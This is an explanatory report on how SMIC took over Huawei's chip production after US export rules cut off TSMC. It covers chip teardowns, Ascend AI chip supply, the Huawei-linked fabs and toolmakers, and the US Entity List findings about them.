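# SMIC, Huawei and the Chip Factories Linked to Huawei

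## How SMIC replaced TSMC as Huawei's chipmaker

Huawei, a Chinese company based in Shenzhen, makes telecommunications equipment, phones and AI hardware. Its chip design arm, HiSilicon, develops the company's own chips, including the Kirin processors in its phones and the Ascend processors that train and run AI models. HiSilicon used to send its most advanced designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry, or manufacturer of chips designed by other companies. US rules ended that arrangement in 2020, and most of the work has since gone to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry.

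Other companies may join SMIC in making chips for Huawei. Journalists, analysts and the US government have tied several Chinese companies to Huawei through funding, staff or customers. They include the chipmakers Pengxinwei, Pengxinxu, SwaySure and SiEn, and SiCarrier, which builds chipmaking tools. Huawei denies planning its own plants. It is unclear whether these firms add to SMIC's capacity or compete with it, and the answer depends partly on how fully SMIC has been able to replace TSMC.

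### Terms

A fab is a factory that prints circuits on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Each wafer is cut into many rectangular dies. A phone processor is usually one die, while an AI chip may combine several dies and a lot of memory in one package. Yield is the share of dies, or of packaged chips, that work. Analysts usually measure fabs in wafers per month, and a fab's capacity can be well above its output when its production lines are not full.

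Chip manufacturing processes have names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm". The number once referred to a length on the chip, but it now indicates a generation of technology and, very roughly, a density of transistors. SMIC calls its 7 nm-class processes N+1, N+2 and N+3.

Chip generations differ largely in how finely a fab can print. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints finer lines than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) method because it uses light of a much shorter wavelength, but export controls keep EUV machines out of China. SMIC instead repeats DUV steps to make finer lines, a technique called multi-patterning. In one common form, the fab prints a row of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and then strips out the original lines, leaving two lines of film for each one removed. Doing this twice gives four. Each repetition adds cost and another chance of misalignment.

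Ordinary working memory is DRAM. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM dies placed right beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of short wires.

### The rules of 2019 and 2020

On 16 May 2019, the US Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates to the Entity List, its list of parties subject to export licence requirements. Anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring an item under US export rules to these companies then needed a licence, as the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, explained when it added 46 more affiliates. The bureau's formal rule, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), appeared in the Federal Register on 21 May, which is why accounts of the date differ by a few days.

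That made it harder for Huawei to buy from American suppliers but left TSMC mostly free to keep making its chips, because a chip made in Taiwan to a Chinese design did not ordinarily count as a US-controlled item.

The department dealt with this a year later through the foreign direct product rule, which extends licence requirements to goods made abroad with US technology. The version that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) issued in May applied to certain foreign-made items when the supplier knew they were going to a company marked "footnote 1" on the Entity List, and it gave that mark to Huawei and its listed affiliates. *BIS Expands Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule With Regard to Huawei* (Capobianco, Dukic and colleagues, 2020) notes that the control covered semiconductor designs by Huawei affiliates such as HiSilicon, if the designs were the direct product of certain US software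 and technology. The control also covered chips that a foundry made from Huawei's designs using certain US equipment, and TSMC's fabs depended on such equipment. Foreign manufacturers now had to obtain a US licence before supplying Huawei with these items, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *BIS Amends Direct Product Rule To Target Huawei* (2020).

The rule took effect on 15 May 2020 and appeared in the Federal Register on 19 May. Certain items already in production could ship until 14 September, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's note *Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Addressing Foreign-Produced Direct Products* (2020).

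A second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), followed on 20 August. It listed more Huawei affiliates and withdrew a temporary licence that had allowed some dealings with the company to continue. The May control had covered only chips that Huawei designed, so Huawei could still buy standard chips from other companies. The August rule required a licence for those sales too.

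Before it lost access to TSMC, Huawei was one of the chipmaker's largest customers, according to Ahmad and Wagner (2026) in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a teardown report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process, they write, and was among the first, with Apple, to use its 5 nm process, N5. They date the end of TSMC's supply to late 2020, which fits the September deadline. Huawei then turned to Qualcomm for the processors in its flagship phones, but export controls limited it to versions without 5G.

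In December 2020 the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List as well, with the strictest licensing policy for equipment needed specifically for processes of 10 nm and below. It later listed several SMIC affiliates. SMIC therefore had to take over from TSMC without EUV machines and with licence requirements on much of the American equipment it used.

SMIC took almost three years to replace TSMC as the maker of Huawei's flagship chips. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping chips on its first 7 nm-class process, N+1. In August 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro with a new processor, the Kirin 9000s. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart for paying clients, found that the chip was the first commercial use of SMIC's N+2 process, as it recalled in *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025). Huawei again had its own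 flagship chip, but N+2 was less advanced than TSMC's N5, the process used for the previous Kirin 9000.

### What the Kirin teardowns found

Huawei and SMIC disclose little about which process makes which chip, so most of what outsiders know comes from teardowns. A laboratory buys a phone, removes the processor and photographs the die to map its functional blocks. It then cuts thin slices through the silicon and uses an electron microscope to measure the distances between wires, gates and other repeating features. These distances help identify the process used to make the chip.

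Before the Mate 70 series launched, it was rumoured to have a 5 nm processor, but TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 70 Pro+* identified the chip as the Kirin 9020, made on N+2. A folding laptop that Huawei launched in May 2025 was also rumoured to have a 5 nm processor, but TechInsights found that its chip was made on N+2 too.

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), published on 11 December, found that the Kirin 9030 in Huawei's Mate 80 series was made with a new process, N+3, which SMIC developed by scaling down its 7 nm technology. The process was still "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Six months earlier, before any N+3 chip had been seen, TechInsights had labelled the process "5nm".

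TechInsights sells its detailed measurements to subscribers, so most public figures come from Ahmad and Wagner's June 2026 teardown of the Kirin 9030 for SemiAnalysis. They compared the chip with a cheap phone processor made on N6, a TSMC process of the 7 nm class. SemiAnalysis was launching a laboratory to compete with TechInsights at the time, so neither company had a reason to protect the other's finding, which makes their agreement on N+3 more credible.

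| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest metal pitch | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Distance between gates | about 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Density (million transistors per mm²) | – | 113.4 | 107.7 |

Metal pitch is the distance from one wire to the next. In the lowest layer of wiring, SMIC's is 32.5 nm, tighter than the 36 nm that Intel uses in a current laptop processor on its much newer 18A process. The comparison made headlines, but it is weak evidence of which process is better. That layer only connects transistors within a cell, the small standard block from which designers assemble logic, and Intel carries power on the back of the chip, which frees room on the front.

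Ahmad and Wagner estimated density from the areas of two common cells rather than by counting transistors. The cells were a simple logic gate (weighted at 60%) and a flip-flop, which stores one bit (40%). Since SMIC and TSMC place their gates the same distance apart, the difference in density comes from the height of the cells (107.7 × 240/228 = 113.4). SMIC made its cells shorter partly by placing electrical contacts directly over the active part of the gate, which TSMC did not do on N6.

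SMIC's process is more complex than TSMC's N6. Its lowest wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, which is consistent with quadruple patterning, while N6 needs only double patterning for the same layer. The fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, are about 32 nm apart, and Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC printed them as a pattern with 128 nm spacing and divided it by four. They say they can tell double from quadruple patterning but cannot assign a layer to EUV, because the slices don't reveal the wavelength of the light. The conclusion that SMIC works without EUV therefore rests on the export ban and on how well DUV explains the measurements.

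N6 is also several years old. The research group Epoch AI compares N+3 with N3P, the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin AI chips, and puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half of N3P's 224 million. The gap in efficiency is wider. In the tests Ahmad and Wagner collected, Apple's low-power phone core did 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Ahmad and Wagner attribute this gap to Huawei's core designs as well as SMIC's process.

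Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro on 7 September 2026. TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that it increased density from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre without shrinking the process. The gain comes from stacking two layers of circuitry. Huawei evidently calculates density differently from SemiAnalysis, since it gives 155 million for the previous generation where SemiAnalysis calculated 113 million, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

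Die photographs of the Kirin 9050 Pro by the analyst Kurnal, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *华为首款"韬定律逻辑折叠"芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), show two dies of about 120.65 mm² each. The video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut the chip open. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that Geekerwan identified the computing die as made on SMIC's N+3 process and the die with the cache and input/output circuits as made on N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. The evidence is weaker than for the Kirin 9030, because neither article gives pitches that would let others check these identifications, and IT之家 took the same ones from a social media user's interpretation of the photographs.

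The two stacked dies in each processor total about 241 mm² of silicon, compared with roughly 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030. If SMIC made the dies, stacking lets Huawei get more out of old processes but uses more of SMIC's wafers per processor, whichever process SMIC used.

### Why AI chips were harder to replace

SMIC had taken over production of Huawei's phone chips by 2023, but the Ascend line went differently, partly because its dies are larger. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to have one. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−D×A), where D is the density of fatal defects and A is the area of the die. If a process yielded 80% on a 140 mm² phone chip (an illustrative figure, since SMIC doesn't publish the real one), it would yield about 35% on a 665 mm² die. That is Epoch AI's figure for the area of each of the two logic dies in the Ascend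 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, another SemiAnalysis report, that this difference made phone processors the better business, so SMIC gave a relatively low share of its capacity to Ascend dies.

Huawei had another source of chips. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC was supposed to have stopped supplying Huawei years earlier, but Huawei had obtained the TSMC dies through intermediaries, in breach of US export controls. Patel and colleagues put the number of dies at more than 2.9 million; the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has given a figure of more than 2 million.

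Either number is large compared with Huawei's sales. Patel and colleagues counted 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024, mostly the older 910B, which has one logic die. They forecast 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 of the two-die 910C. Those chips would require between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies in total, before packaging losses. The TSMC stock could have covered nearly all of them, but probably did not, because SMIC was also making Ascend dies over the same period and the shipment figures include them. Since the split between the two foundries is unknown, Ascend shipments in those years are poor evidence of what SMIC could make.

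In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of Ascend dies to run out within nine months, and in Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up the last of its foreign stockpile during 2026. Patel and colleagues also believe that Huawei was still getting network switches and a data-centre processor made at TSMC through shell companies, which would free SMIC's lines for Ascend. This is less well established than the stock of Ascend dies.

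The Ascend 950, Huawei's 2026 generation, should show whether SMIC can supply its AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to depend much more heavily on SMIC than earlier generations did, and thinks Huawei reduced the logic dies from 665 mm² to about 400 mm² each to improve yield. No laboratory appears to have published a physical teardown yet, which would do much to establish who made the chip and what memory it uses. The closest substitute is *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), which reports timing tests on a working Ascend 950PR. The processor's cores fell into two groups by response time, consistent with two dies. The paper also reports that Huawei sells the chip in several grades because only a fraction of dies and memory stacks meet the full specification. Timing tests cannot identify the manufacturer, however, and may not settle the type of memory. Shan and Patel list it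 as HBM, while Epoch AI thinks it is probably something slower because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM.

### A process can move between factories

The case that SMIC made the Kirin 9030 rests on similarities between the chip's N+3 process and SMIC's earlier N+2 process. N+3 keeps several of N+2's dimensions, including those of the two thickest wiring layers at the top, and has the same unusual ratio of three vertical wires to every two gates. These similarities are good evidence of whose process was used, but weaker evidence of which factory made the chip.

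Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another Shanghai foundry, at the government's direction. A die made by Hua Hong with one of those processes could have much the same pitches under the microscope as one made by SMIC. The same could be true of a die from a Huawei-linked fab, if one had adopted SMIC's methods, so examining a die can't establish who owns the fab that made it.

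A teardown also can't show how many wafers were made or how many good chips came off each one, because phones on sale contain only chips that passed their tests, and the rejects never reach the laboratory. Those figures have to come from other kinds of evidence. A teardown can show that a process works well enough to sell phones, and the markings on a package may show when a chip was packaged. In one Mate 80 variant, for example, Ahmad and Wagner found memory from the Chinese firm CXMT that was packaged in week 45 of 2025, while other units had Samsung memory.

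So far, teardowns have not shown the Huawei-linked fabs making any of these chips. TechInsights and SemiAnalysis have concluded that the Kirin generations from the 9000s to the 9030 were made on SMIC processes. Even Patel and colleagues, who believe that Huawei owns and operates several of the linked fabs, wrote in September 2025 that Huawei still outsourced all of its high-volume chip production to SMIC.

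## Who runs the Huawei-linked fabs and toolmakers, according to press and industry reports

The claim that Huawei has its own chip factories is based on company records, satellite photographs and people who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously, because teardowns can't show who owns a fab. The reports mix four different ties. Huawei could own a fab, fund it, run it or just buy its chips, and any of these can be true without the others. Apple, for instance, buys its processors from TSMC but owns none of TSMC's fabs.

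Ownership is the easiest tie to check, because Chinese companies register their shareholders. Local governments formally own most of the linked firms. Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, a city investment company, wholly owns the Shenzhen chipmakers, according to *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* (Tsai and Li, May 2025), an article in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES that relays South Korean reporting. Qingdao's state-assets agency oversees SiEn, and Dongguan's oversees Dongguan Guangmao. SwaySure started in March 2022 with 5 billion yuan ($745 million) of registered capital, all under the control of Shenzhen's state assets, according to *SwaySure Yukio Sakamoto to Break into DRAM Industry* (Wang, 2022).

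Public money therefore pays for much of this. Shenzhen set up the investment company in 2019 mainly to create a supply chain for Huawei, soon after the US put Huawei on the Entity List, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in TrendForce's *Chinese Government Invests in Huawei Supply Chain* (2023).

Nikkei Asia's *Huawei's web of chipmaking firms scales up independent supply chains* reports that Huawei has invested in more than 60 semiconductor companies through vehicles such as its subsidiary Hubble. The disclosed stakes are often small, such as 2% of HHCK, which makes packaging materials, and 4% of Vertilite, which makes chips for optical communications. Tsai and Li repeat a Bloomberg report that Huawei also invested in Pengxinwei, Pengxinxu and SwaySure alongside the Shenzhen fund. That is hard to reconcile with the fund wholly owning the three companies, unless Huawei's money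 took some form other than shares.

### The firms

Most of what is known about the individual firms comes from a few news stories. The Standard's *Huawei works way around ban* carries Bloomberg's 2022 report on Pengxinwei. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* summarises a Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) presentation that Bloomberg reported on in 2023. The SIA is the trade group of US chip companies. Nikkei Asia wrote about SiEn and SwaySure in December 2024, in an article that a forum member copied into *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. Nikkei Asia covered the linked firms again in 2026 in *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. The fullest account of SiCarrier is a May 2025 Reuters story by Pan, Zhu and colleagues.

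| Firm | Place and origin | Products and process | Reported tie to Huawei | Basis for the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pengxinwei (PXW) | Shenzhen, near Huawei's headquarters; a startup in 2022 | Image sensors and radio chips (2023 report); research and pilot lines (2026 report) | Former Huawei executive in charge; Huawei the expected main customer | Public records, satellite photos and unnamed sources (The Standard) |
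| Pengxinxu (Pensun, PST) | Shenzhen; earlier known as PXX | Logic chips at 28 and 40 nm | Help with building its fab | SIA presentation (Tom's Hardware) |
| SwaySure (SWX) | Shenzhen; March 2022 | DRAM | Supplier to Huawei; support from Huawei engineers | SIA presentation (Tom's Hardware); unnamed sources (Nikkei Asia, 2024) |
| SiEn | Qingdao; founder Zhang Rujing also co-founded SMIC | Microcontrollers and power chips at 28–180 nm; test production at 14 nm | Sale of a plant to Huawei; support from Huawei engineers | SIA presentation (Tom's Hardware); unnamed sources (Nikkei Asia, 2024) |
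| Dongguan Guangmao | Dongguan; late 2023 | Aims to make chips below 10 nm | Support from Huawei and the city | Unnamed sources (Nikkei Asia) |
| Fujian Jinhua (JHICC) | Fujian; a former memory maker | Formerly DRAM; now a test site for Chinese tools and materials | Sale of a plant to Huawei | SIA presentation (Tom's Hardware) |
| SiCarrier | Shenzhen; 2021 | Chipmaking tools | Origin in a Huawei unit; staff on loan from Huawei | Industry executives and an unnamed source (Pan and colleagues) |

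Pengxinxu's names cause a lot of confusion. eeNews Europe's *Huawei reportedly building secret fab network* calls it PengXinXu or PXX, while most other reports call it Pensun or PST. Pengxinxu is a different company from Pengxinwei.

### Reports from 2022 to 2024

When Bloomberg first wrote about Pengxinwei, the company was still ordering equipment, some of it from foreign suppliers, and planned to take delivery as early as the first half of 2023. Public records and satellite photographs supported the details about its site and management. The prediction that Huawei would buy most or all of its chips came from unnamed people, before the factory was running.

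According to the SIA presentation, Huawei had acquired facilities from JHICC and SiEn and was helping Pengxinwei and Pengxinxu build theirs, while SwaySure was to be a supplier. Tom's Hardware thought these five fabs could make it easier for Huawei to get ordinary logic, memory and power chips but could not produce its advanced processors. The SIA also estimated that Huawei had received $30 billion in government funding, according to Fox Business' *Huawei building secret chip network to dodge US sanctions*, but that total covers the whole effort and doesn't show who paid for any one fab.

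The presentation made a stronger claim about ownership than most later reports. The SIA and Tsai and Li could both be right if Huawei bought a plant from SiEn while Qingdao's government kept control of the company. The list had some influence in Washington. When US officials later considered sanctions on SiEn, SwaySure and Pengxinxu, Bloomberg's *US said to weigh sanctions against Huawei's secretive Chinese semiconductor supply network* noted that most of the candidates had already appeared in reports of fabs that Huawei was acquiring or building.

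Nikkei Asia's December 2024 article is better evidence about who runs the fabs, because its sources described what Huawei's people did there. Huawei had hired hundreds of engineers with experience at companies such as TSMC, Intel and Applied Materials and sent them in task forces to its production partners. They sat in on technical meetings and advised on production problems. One task force had worked with SiEn for two years. In that time, SiEn built two more plants and began test production at 14 nm, with 7 nm as its next goal. Sources also attributed SwaySure's rapid progress in DRAM to Huawei's support.

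Advisers can have a lot of influence over a fab without running it. Huawei sent a similar team to SJ Semiconductor, a chip-packaging company in Jiangyin, and one source told Nikkei Asia in 2026 that Huawei had given technical support to Hua Hong. Hua Hong does not appear in the counts of Huawei's fabs, though it probably should if sending engineers were enough to make a fab Huawei's.

In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) claimed that Huawei controls the whole network. Their satellite photographs show Pengjin High-Tech, a gallium nitride startup, building a cleanroom across the street from Pengxinwei, and a new Pengxinxu fab beside one of SMIC's. Patel and colleagues think that such neighbours share equipment. The buildings are close enough to do so easily, but it would be very hard to see a tool being moved between them by satellite.

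They also estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. Because the estimate covers firms they had already assigned to Huawei, it indicates how large the network is if Huawei controls it, but is not evidence that it does.

### Satellite images of Guanlan

In May 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of three chip sites in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. According to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*, the newspaper called Huawei the key player behind all three, citing its reporters' visits near the sites and several people familiar with the matter.

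The newspaper compared images from 2022 with images from April 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production*. SiCarrier owned one of the sites, SwaySure owned another, and Huawei owned the third. TrendForce also distinguishes Huawei's site from the two start-ups' plants.

The images are good evidence that three large plants were built quickly and in the same distinctive style, but weaker evidence that they share an owner. Shenzhen's government owns both SiCarrier and SwaySure, which could explain the resemblance without Huawei. The Financial Times relied on its sources for Huawei's role. They said Huawei attracted investment for the two firms and shared staff and technology with them.

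Reports disagree even about who runs the third building. The Financial Times had identified the plant as Huawei's, but Tsai and Li report that, according to sources, it probably belonged to SwaySure. The Elec, the Korean outlet that much of their article draws on, concluded from its own satellite analysis that SwaySure runs three fabs.

Accounts also differ on whether the plants were working. According to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, the report meant that Huawei had started up its own plant and was making 7 nm chips there for phones and AI. Asia Business Daily wrote that the plants were still in testing and might need at least another year to become fully operational. Asia Business Daily's account fits better with SemiAnalysis's statement four months later that SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume chips.

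In August 2025 the Financial Times reported on three plants that would make AI chips for Huawei, one starting by the end of the year and two in 2026. Their ownership was unclear, according to Reuters' *China aims to triple AI chip output, reduce Nvidia's dependency* (2025). TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025) gives the same account. These plants may well be different from the three Guanlan sites, since one of those sites belongs to a toolmaker and another to a memory company.

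### Why the counts differ

Published counts of Huawei's fabs range from three to 11, largely because the sources count different things. In 2023, the SIA counted five fabs, one for each of five companies. The Financial Times's May report covered three sites, all in one district, including one that belonged to a toolmaker. The DIGITIMES series *Huawei's shadow fabs* (2025) counts three companies: Pengxinwei, SwaySure and Pengxinxu.

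The figure of 11 comes from The Elec and another Korean outlet, Quasarzone. Tsai and Li name seven firms behind it, namely the six chipmakers in the table and Pengjin High-Tech. Ten research sites would bring the total to around 20. Some of the research sites are so large that analysts suspect they also make chips in small volumes.

Tsai and Li also count nine production fabs, with five at SiEn, two at Pengxinwei and two at Pengxinxu. They list none at SwaySure, where The Elec counted three in its satellite analysis. Adding those three makes 12, before counting any at JHICC, Guangmao or Pengjin, so the total of 11 is best treated as a rough estimate.

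The same article reports that at least five of the fabs can make chips below 7 nm, including sites at SiEn, Guangmao, Pengxinxu, Pengxinwei and SwaySure. This is hard to believe, since SiEn had been testing 14 nm production five months earlier and Guangmao was about a year and a half old. SwaySure makes DRAM, which doesn't use the same process names as logic chips. SMIC, with far more experience, was still selling 7 nm-class chips at the time.

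### Pilot lines and a rumoured DRAM plant

Nikkei Asia's 2026 article describes more modest roles for the linked firms. Pengxinwei had become an important research base for Huawei's chip development, with pilot lines for test production. A pilot line makes small numbers of wafers so that engineers can find faults in a process before a fab adopts it for mass production. JHICC let Chinese companies try out new equipment and materials on a working line. Guangmao aimed to make chips more advanced than 10 nm, with support from Huawei and the Dongguan government.

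These claims also come from unnamed people, but they are specific and consistent with teardowns, which have found chips made with SMIC's processes in Huawei's phones. They suggest that Huawei could strongly influence what Pengxinwei does even if Pengxinwei makes few chips.

In July 2026, Li (2026) wrote in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* that Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government were reportedly building a memory plant in Shenzhen. The same month, DIGITIMES's *華為傳進軍DRAM製造 深圳蓋12吋晶圓廠挑戰記憶體三雄* (2026) gave a target of 140,000 wafers per month, starting with a 28 nm process. That would be more than half of the roughly 250,000 a month that SemiAnalysis attributed to CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, in 2025.

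All these details come from one account on the social network X, according to the technology site tbreak, so the number of outlets that carried the story adds little to its credibility. Another site, Wccftech, rated the story "plausible" and put its confidence at 55%. *Huawei Reportedly Plans In-House DRAM Production with SwaySure*, published by it-daily, notes that nobody has independently confirmed the story.

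Part of the leak may also be old. According to the leak, a former executive of Elpida, a defunct Japanese memory maker, had joined as a strategist. This could be Yukio Sakamoto, Elpida's former president, whom SwaySure hired in 2022 and who has since died, or it could be someone else.

If the plant exists, it may not help much with Huawei's AI chips at first. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT's DRAM process was already between 17 and 19 nm in 2024, so a 28 nm plant would start well behind it. In its presentation, the SIA expected SwaySure to make memory for cars, consumer electronics and wearables, and 28 nm DRAM seems better suited to those than to HBM.

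TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* linked the DRAM project to an alleged network of 11 Huawei fabs. That number is The Elec's 2025 count, as tbreak's account of the story shows. The SIA had connected Huawei and SwaySure in 2023, although TechRadar dated the first link between them to the Financial Times's 2025 images.

### What SiCarrier makes, and whether it runs fabs

SiCarrier grew out of a Huawei unit that made chipmaking tools, according to industry executives who spoke to Pan and colleagues. Huawei later lent it several people from HiSilicon, one source said. Bloomberg's 2023 investigation found that patents had moved between Huawei and SiCarrier, but summaries of it differ on the direction. According to TrendForce, SiCarrier transferred more than a dozen patented technologies to Huawei, while according to Innovation Village's *Huawei reportedly building a self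 sufficient chip network using state investment fund*, Huawei transferred patents to SiCarrier. The second version seems more natural for a company that began inside Huawei.

In March 2025 SiCarrier brought a catalogue of 30 machines named after Chinese mountains to Semicon China, a trade fair in Shanghai. The machines ranged from etching tools, which remove material from a wafer, to inspection equipment. Pan and colleagues also reviewed 92 Chinese patents that two SiCarrier companies had filed since October 2022, covering machines for depositing thin films, parts for DUV lithography systems and methods of multi-patterning. A subsidiary, Qiyunfang, has since released two chip-design programs, according to TrendForce's *Huawei-Related Firms Spur China's Chip Buildout Across Materials, Photoresist, and EDA* (2025).

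Far less is known about which of the machines work in a fab. Two sources told Pan and colleagues that most of the range was still in development and not ready for production. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein thought it "nearly impossible" for such a young company to have developed and fully verified machines this complex. SiCarrier did not show its lithography systems at the fair. It has a late-2023 patent for reaching 5 nm-class performance with DUV and quadruple patterning, but a company can patent a method without having used it to make chips at a useful yield.

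Some foundries have bought SiCarrier's tools, partly to show support for a government venture. The Elec reported that one SwaySure fab uses only Chinese-made tools from SiCarrier. Satellite images can't show which machines are inside a building, and a memory fab needs lithography, the one kind of tool SiCarrier did not display at its stand. The claim would need a source inside the fab or a supplier's delivery records to be convincing.

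SemiAnalysis and Reuters differ over whether SiCarrier also builds fabs. In May 2025, Pan and colleagues at Reuters reported that the Shenzhen government wanted to raise about $2.8 billion by selling about 25% of a SiCarrier unit valued at 80 billion yuan ($11 billion). Most of the money would go to research, and the unit did not include the lithography business. In a September report on Ascend production, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that SiCarrier had raised the $2.8 billion and was paying for fabs dedicated to Huawei and staffed by Huawei employees.

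Both could be partly right if SiCarrier's plans changed over the summer, or if it has other units that build fabs. A toolmaker also has good reason to run a small production line to test its machines on real wafers, and SiCarrier's site in Guanlan could be for that. But Patel and colleagues cite no evidence for where the money went, whereas Pan and colleagues spoke to ten people with knowledge of the business. There is good evidence that SiCarrier makes tools, but the claim that it builds Huawei's fabs still comes mostly from SemiAnalysis.

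Toolmakers work closely with foundries to adjust their machines, and three of Reuters' sources said that some customers were reluctant to use SiCarrier's tools because they feared trade secrets would reach Huawei. One source called this a bigger problem than the products themselves. Foundries would presumably worry even more if SiCarrier were also building fabs that might compete with them.

### What Huawei denies

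Huawei has responded to several of these reports, each time addressing a somewhat different claim. According to SamMobile, Huawei responded to Bloomberg's investigation of the Shenzhen fund by saying that it receives no government assistance.

| Date | Claim | Huawei's position | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | A Shenzhen state fund is building a chip supply chain for Huawei | It receives no government assistance | SamMobile |
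| May 2025 | Huawei is behind SiCarrier's and SwaySure's plants in Guanlan | It has no connection with either company | Asia Business Daily |
| May 2025 | SiCarrier came out of a Huawei unit and has Huawei staff | It is not affiliated with SiCarrier | Pan and colleagues |
| August 2025 | Three plants will make AI chips for Huawei | It has no plans for its own plants | Reuters |
| July 2026 | Huawei runs 11 fabs behind state-owned fronts | The network does not exist | TechRadar |

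The August 2025 denial and the report could both be true. A state-owned fab that makes chips only for Huawei is not Huawei's own plant, and the Financial Times had left open who owned the three fabs. Similarly, Huawei could have lent engineers to SiCarrier without owning shares in it, and in business "affiliated" often means owning shares.

The denial of any connection with SiCarrier and SwaySure is broader. It conflicts with Reuters' report of staff on loan and Nikkei Asia's report of Huawei's support for SwaySure. The reports are more persuasive on this point because the two news organisations found similar arrangements through their own sources. Huawei did not respond to Nikkei Asia in 2024 or 2026.

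SiCarrier's position is less clear. Ali (2025), in *SiCarrier known as China's ASML seeks $2.8 billion in funding*, writes that both companies deny the ties, citing Reuters, but in the Reuters story only Huawei denies them, and SiCarrier did not reply.

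## What the US government has determined about these firms

The US government has put most of the Huawei-linked firms on the Entity List, and its stated reasons are the closest thing to an official finding about them. The Commerce Department listed Pengxinwei in December 2022 and SiCarrier, Pengxinxu, SiEn and SwaySure in December 2024, each time giving its reasons in only a few sentences.

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. To add a company, they need "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

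The committee doesn't publish the facts it relies on, so outsiders can't check them. Its findings may also not be independent of earlier press and industry reports, some of which had already named the same firms.

### Pengxinwei in 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) added 36 entities on 16 December 2022, including Pengxinwei, listed under its English name, PXW Semiconductor Manufactory. The bureau had information that Pengxinwei posed a risk of diversion, meaning that goods sold to it might end up with another company on the list.

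The bureau did not name the other company, so the 2022 rule is weak evidence that Pengxinwei is tied to Huawei. Huawei is the obvious candidate, since Bloomberg had reported that year that it would probably buy most of Pengxinwei's chips, but SMIC was on the list too. In the next paragraph of the rule, the bureau listed the memory maker YMTC as a diversion risk and did name the possible recipients, Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. In Pengxinwei's case, officials may have been less sure who the recipient was, or they may have wanted to protect a source.

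The listing came just before Pengxinwei hoped to start receiving its equipment. It required suppliers to get a licence to sell the company anything subject to US export rules, and the bureau would review applications with a presumption of denial.

### The Huawei finding of 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added 140 entities on 2 December 2024. The bureau named Huawei in its reasons for adding ten of them, including Pengxinxu, SiEn, SwaySure and two companies under SiCarrier's English and Chinese names, Shenzhen SiCarrier Technologies and Shenzhen Xinkailai Industrial Machinery.

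The bureau found that the ten firms posed a "significant risk of contributing to the efforts of Huawei" to support the Chinese government's goal of making advanced chips at home, which would support its military modernisation. This finding does not establish that Huawei owns shares in any of them, because a company could pose that risk by selling Huawei chips or tools, or by running a production line for it.

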